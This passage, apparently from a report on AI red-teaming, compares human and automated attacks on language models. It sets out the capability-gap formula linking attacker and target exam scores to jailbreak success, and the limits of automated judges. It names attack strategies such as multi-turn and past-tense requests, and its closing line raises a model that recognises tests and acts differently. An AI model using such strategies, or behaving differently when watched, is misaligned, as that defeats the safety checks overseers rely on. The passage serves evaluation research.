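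Of the 347 cases that involved automation, 187 also included manual sessions. These succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated cases. Human involvement may not have caused the lower success rate, since people may have turned to a script only after failing by hand on a harder challenge.

A fairer comparison would be difficult to design. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that open competitions attract many beginners, so the average entrant's performance understates what skilled people can do. Comparing by number of attempts is no better, because an automated method may make thousands of times as many attempts as a person and still find more failures per hour.

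People and programs also find different attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, note that human red-teamers often miss unnatural strings of text that automated searches discover. But people came up with spreading a request over several turns and asking about it in the past tense, which automated methods didn't find on their own. Both strategies worked on many models.

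The system in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which selects attacks from a library and can also devise new ones, succeeded more often with both human-devised attacks and its own than with either alone. Its success rate was 75% when the library held only human-devised attacks and 78% when it held only the system's own. With both, the paper gives 82% in a table and 86% in the text. Either figure suggests that adding the system's attacks to the human ones helped, but overall success rates don't show whether the two sets exposed different weaknesses.

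### When the target is more capable than the attacker

An overseer of a very capable model may have only weaker models to use as attackers. To find out how much this matters, Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They removed the refusals from 22 openly released models and used them as attackers. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used existing methods, including PAIR and TAP, to pursue 50 HarmBench goals, and succeeded on a goal if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

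They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to break. What best predicted the outcome was the gap between the two. If the attacker answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly and the target a share $t$, the gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

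For the median target, the attack success rate $S$ per goal followed

$$\log\frac{S}{1-S} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

The table applies this formula to an attacker that scores 60%. The last column treats the 50 goals as independent.

| Target's score | Predicted share of goals reached | Chance of reaching none of 50 goals |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | almost zero |
| 60% | 31% | almost zero |
| 80% | 8% | 2% |
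| 90% | 2% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 76% |

The attacker would probably find no failures in the target in the last row even if that target's safety training were no better than average, so an overseer would be wrong to treat the result as a sign of unusual safety. Finding no failures in the target that scores 60% would be strong evidence that it is harder to break than most models of its capability.

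The lower rows are less certain than the formula suggests. At a gap of −3.5, the formula predicts a success rate of about 0.1%, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that observed rates beyond that gap were no higher than 20%. Safety training can also outweigh capability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores suggested, perhaps because some refused too readily and one had apparently undergone adversarial training.

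Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teaming will become less effective as models improve. They represent a person as an attacker that scores 89.8% on the exam. By the formula, that attacker would reach 31% of goals against a target with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 0.7% against one that scores 99%. However, no people took part in the experiment. A person can reuse a trick discovered on one goal for the next, which the four tested methods didn't do. The researchers acknowledge that these methods don't cover everything a human attacker might try.

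An exam is also an indirect measure of skill at attacking. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and mathematics. The researchers suggest that persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

All of these attackers followed written instructions, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that their formula may not hold if training makes a weak model a much stronger attacker. The AdvGRPO results suggest that training can do this, since a small Qwen model usually failed against GPT-4.1 before training and usually succeeded afterward. An overseer with a weak attacker is more likely to find failures if it can train the attacker on the real target, as was necessary with SEMA-Auto for the most heavily defended models.

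A weak judge limits the search less than a weak attacker does. When Panfilov and colleagues gave the same attacker better judges, the share of goals reached within 25 attempts hardly changed. Better judges only helped pick out the most promising attempt. An overseer can therefore search with a weak judge and have a better one, if one exists, review all the replies afterwards.

### What people still have to judge

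In papers published in 2026 by researchers at AI developers, automated attackers do the repetitive part of red-teaming. Tava describes PyRIT, Microsoft's automated testing framework, as a tool for recurring tasks. He also cites a lesson, drawn from tests of more than 100 AI products, that human judgment remains essential to red-teaming as a whole. The attacker in *GPT-Red* works without a person's help, but only within a scenario that specifies what counts as success and whether the attacker can hold a conversation with the defender.

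Language coverage is another gap. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, NVIDIA's researchers note that they neither trained nor tested their general-purpose attacker specifically for languages other than English. If that attacker found no failures, an overseer would learn little about how the target treats users who write in Yoruba or Thai. The researchers also recommend better evaluators for individual goals, because confidence in the results depends on those evaluators.

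Better evaluators are hard to automate, as Ziegler and colleagues found in 2022 when they tried to train a language model to write the attacks on their injury classifier. They had no automatic way to tell whether an attack had succeeded. They reasoned that a language model that could reliably spot injuries the classifier missed would be a better classifier, and they could use it to replace the old one.

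As a substitute, the team trained two classifiers on slightly different data and rewarded the attacker for examples on which the two disagreed. A disagreement proves that one classifier is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Often the mistaken one had flagged a harmless sentence, so the attacker had found a false alarm instead of a missed injury. The attacks also became repetitive, and the team went back to human attackers.

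The problem is milder when the judge can use information or time that the target doesn't have. A slow, expensive judge can find failures in a fast target, and a program can check whether code runs. But where nobody can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one, as may happen with advanced chemistry, running the attacker longer only produces more replies that nobody can classify. If specialists can tell the difference, an overseer can rely on only as much of the search as they have time to check.

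More attacks also can't settle how a target behaves in ordinary use if it can recognise a test and acts differently when it does.
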